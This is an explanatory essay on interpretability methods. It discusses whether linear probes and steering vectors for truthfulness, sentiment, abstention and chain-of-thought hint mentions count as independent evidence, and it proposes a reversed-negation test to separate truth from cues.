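Methods with the same input can also fail together. A forum post, *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, reports that CCS and other unsupervised methods based on contrast pairs do worse when the right answers in the training questions are unbalanced. Normalization is a likely reason. If the right answer is "yes" for a share p of the questions, subtracting the average "Yes" activation also removes part of the truth signal, and the remaining variance is proportional to 4p(1 − p). At p = 0.9, that variance is 36% of its value for balanced questions, so another feature can dominate more easily. Checking CCS against the principal component wouldn't reveal the problem, because both lose the same signal.

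### Different best directions for probing and steering

Someone could object that a probe and a steering vector should count as separate evidence because they are often different directions. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much the best probe and the best steering vector differ in three assistant models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For truthfulness and for sentiment, they computed 14 directions, ranging from a discriminant that corrects strongly for variation within each class to the plain mean difference. They tested each direction as both a probe and a steering vector.

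Stronger steering changes all of the model's behavior more, so a direction could seem to steer well just because it disturbs the model more. To prevent this, they compared all the directions at the same *side effect*, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without steering on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. This is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and it is zero if steering changes nothing. They ran each direction at six strengths and estimated its steering effect at a fixed divergence, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 depending on the model and concept. This controls for disturbance only on neutral text, so two directions with equal side effects there could still disrupt the actual task by different amounts.

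For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood gap between the true answer and the false answer with the highest likelihood. For sentiment, it was the change in the log-odds of eight positive words, such as "great", versus eight negative words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference scored only 0.60 to 0.89 as a probe. But directions closer to the mean difference were better for steering. On truthfulness, the direction near the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers in each model, for a total of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of the Llama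 model, where the mean difference pushed answers slightly the wrong way.

These 59 results come from only three models and two sets of texts, so they aren't 59 separate confirmations. In four of them, the range of near-best probes also overlapped the range of near-best steering directions. But the pattern held when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering, even though this change affected some of their other results. On sentiment, the direction near the best probe originally steered 76% to 100% as strongly as the mean difference, but only 22% to 54% as strongly with matched texts. Matching the texts makes the comparison between directions fairer, but it also makes a cue in those texts more likely to affect both results.

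### Why different directions can share a flaw

All 14 directions come from the same two class averages and the same table of within-class variation. In the two-number model with a partly correlated cue, the discriminant and the mean difference also pointed in clearly different directions, but both gave the cue positive weight.

Sadeghi and Becker's analysis shows that the steering results depend closely on one vector, the mean difference. They predicted each direction's effect from its cosine with the mean difference and how strongly it could be applied within the side-effect budget. Across the 14 directions, the predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00 in every combination of model and concept. For one intermediate direction in the Llama model, the predicted and measured truthfulness effects were both 74% of the mean difference's effect. The predictions were too low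 for some sentiment vectors and for most directions in Gemma, so parts of a direction that are perpendicular to the mean difference can also matter. Even so, many of the steering successes largely reflect the mean difference's effect at different strengths.

Sadeghi and Becker used TruthfulQA both to find the truthfulness directions and to test them. They used different questions for each step, but they acknowledge that they can't distinguish a better truthfulness direction from one that fits this dataset better. They didn't test the directions on other truthfulness data.

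The opening negations in TruthfulQA make this a practical concern. A probe could gain accuracy by detecting them, and a vector that makes "No" more likely would tend to make the true answers more likely too. The experiment doesn't show how much either effect contributed.

Agreement between models has the same limitation. Sadeghi and Becker transferred each probe to the other two models, using a linear map fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's own performance above chance. This shows that different models represent the contrast in related ways, but all three models had processed the same true and false answers, including any cues in them.

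A later part of the experiment shows more clearly how one confound could explain success at both probing and steering. Three models each answered 4,000 factual questions from PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects, with the option to write "I don't know". Each model answered every question six times, and a question was labelled "unknown" if none of the six answers was correct. A probe for this label had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.95. Steering towards "unknown" turned many of the models' inconsistent wrong answers into "I don't know". Abstentions on those questions rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models.

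In 68% to 92% of the questions labelled "unknown", the model's main answer had been "I don't know". The probe may therefore detect that the model is about to abstain, and the vector may simply make it abstain. Their agreement doesn't establish that the models represent whether they can find the answer and use this to decide whether to abstain. Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge that the mean difference mostly separates abstentions from correct answers, and they didn't compute one from wrong answers alone. They did show that random directions with the same side effect raised abstentions by only 1 to 9 points, which rules out general disturbance as the main cause, but not the confound in the labels.

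### Similar effects from almost perpendicular vectors

Steering vectors may also have similar effects without sharing a direction. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave three models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a suggestion from a Stanford professor. They wanted the models to mention the hint in the reasoning they write before answering, and made steering vectors for this in four ways:

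- the mean difference between a model's own responses that mentioned the hint and those that didn't
- the mean difference between two kinds of response written from templates
- a vector optimized to make the model write a response that mentions the particular hint
- a vector optimized to make the model write a fixed sentence about considering hints in general

In Gemma-3 12B, each of the four vectors raised the share of responses that mentioned the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The optimized vectors were almost perpendicular to the mean differences, with cosine similarities between -0.04 and 0.04. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues conclude that vectors with similar effects on behaviour don't necessarily share a direction.

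The evidence for this is weaker than those figures suggest, because the cosines and the large effects come from different tests. The researchers compared the directions of the four vectors on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On that benchmark, the mean-difference vector raised mentions of the hint by only 6 points in Gemma-3 12B, and the 90% confidence interval included zero. The two smaller models showed little or no reliable effect with any of the methods, so similar effects in those models are weak evidence. A vector from a third benchmark did transfer to MMLU despite a cosine of 0.04 with the MMLU vector. But the researchers added the two vectors at different layers, 3 and 10, and the layers in between might turn one direction into one closer to the other.

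Probe performance didn't predict the steering effect in this study either. Of the four kinds of hint on GPQA, the one with the best probe in Gemma-3 12B (AUROC 0.66) had the smallest steering effect, 1 point. Another, with an AUROC of 0.64, had an effect of 18 points. But the probes all scored between 0.61 and 0.66, too narrow a range to reveal much of a relationship.

If the finding about directions holds up, two vectors can have similar steering effects without that being good evidence that they contain the same feature. Low cosine similarity between the vectors doesn't make them independent evidence either, since all four methods used the same training prompts.

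An AI judge decided which of the model's own responses mentioned the hint, so its errors could have distorted the first vector. The comparison rules out those labeling errors as the explanation for the first vector's effect, because the vector made from templates had a similar effect without using the judge's labels. But the same judge scored all the steered responses, so scoring errors could still affect every result.

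### A test where truth and negation predict different results

A new result helps show whether a direction represents the concept or a cue only if the two explanations predict different outcomes. Researchers can get such a result by making a direction from a separately built dataset. For example, they could make a truth vector from statements about cities and their negations, where the word "not" is equally common in true and false statements, and use it to steer a model on TruthfulQA. If steering makes the answers more truthful, the improvement is unlikely to come from a preference for negation learned from the training texts. Separate datasets can still share cues, especially if the same language model wrote both or if both label commonly believed statements as true.

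We can also test an existing vector on questions where the suspected cue is reversed. For example, to find out whether a truthfulness vector made from TruthfulQA moves a model towards the truth or just towards "No", we can write two questions about each fact, so that the true answer opens with "No" in one and "Yes" in the other.

| Version | Question | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
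| Usual cue | Do swallowed watermelon seeds grow inside you? | No, they pass through you. | Yes, they grow inside you. |
| Reversed cue | Do swallowed watermelon seeds pass through you? | Yes, they pass through you. | No, they grow inside you. |

For each question, we subtract the log probability of the false answer from that of the true one and measure how much steering changes the difference. If the vector contains only truth, steering should increase the difference in both the usual and reversed versions. If it contains only negation, steering should increase the difference in the usual version and decrease it in the reversed one. A probe based on negation would pick the true answer in the usual version and the false answer in the reversed one. An ordinary TruthfulQA test can't separate truth from negation this clearly, because when negation favours one answer, it's usually the true one.

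We need to choose the vector's strength and sign before looking at the reversed questions, because otherwise we could turn a failure into a success by flipping the sign. Farquhar and colleagues took a similar precaution in their experiment with Alice, the character who avoids the answer "company". They chose each probe's sign using only texts about other topics, so they could see whether a probe reversed its answers for companies.

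Let t be the part of the steering effect that favours true answers and n the part that favours negation. If these parts add, the effect is t + n with the usual cue and t − n with the reversed cue. Half the sum of the two effects is then t, and half their difference is n.

Suppose steering widens the average gap by 0.50 with the usual cue and narrows it by 0.30 with the reversed cue. Then

t = ½(0.50 − 0.30) = 0.10

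n = ½(0.50 + 0.30) = 0.40

Most of this vector's effect comes from negation, but an ordinary test would still make it look like a truthfulness vector. In TruthfulQA, true answers open with a negation about 19 percentage points more often than false ones. If negation has the same effect there, the vector widens the average gap between true and false answers by 0.10 + 0.19 × 0.40, or about 0.18. A vector with no effect on truth would still widen it by about 0.08.

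The test needs many questions. If the steering effect has a standard deviation of 1 across questions, 200 questions in each version give a standard error of about 0.05 for t, so the estimate of 0.10 would be only two standard errors above zero. With 800 in each version, the standard error would be about 0.025.

Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. Random vectors with the same side effect would show how much steering in an arbitrary direction changes the gap in each version, which matters if the model is less certain about one wording of the question. We could also make a negation vector from sentences whose truth is unknown, such as "There is milk in the fridge" and "There is no milk in the fridge". If this vector also widens the gap in one version and narrows it in the other, negation would be a more convincing explanation of the original result.

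The probe and the steering vector each have to pass this test, because one can pass while the other fails. For example, a trained probe that has learned to discount negation could identify the true answer in both versions, while steering with the mean difference from the same answers pushes the model towards "No" in both.

We can test length at the same time by making the true answer the longer one in half the questions of each version. We can then use the four groups to get separate estimates for truth, negation and length, with the same arithmetic that separated context from format in Devbunova's prompts.
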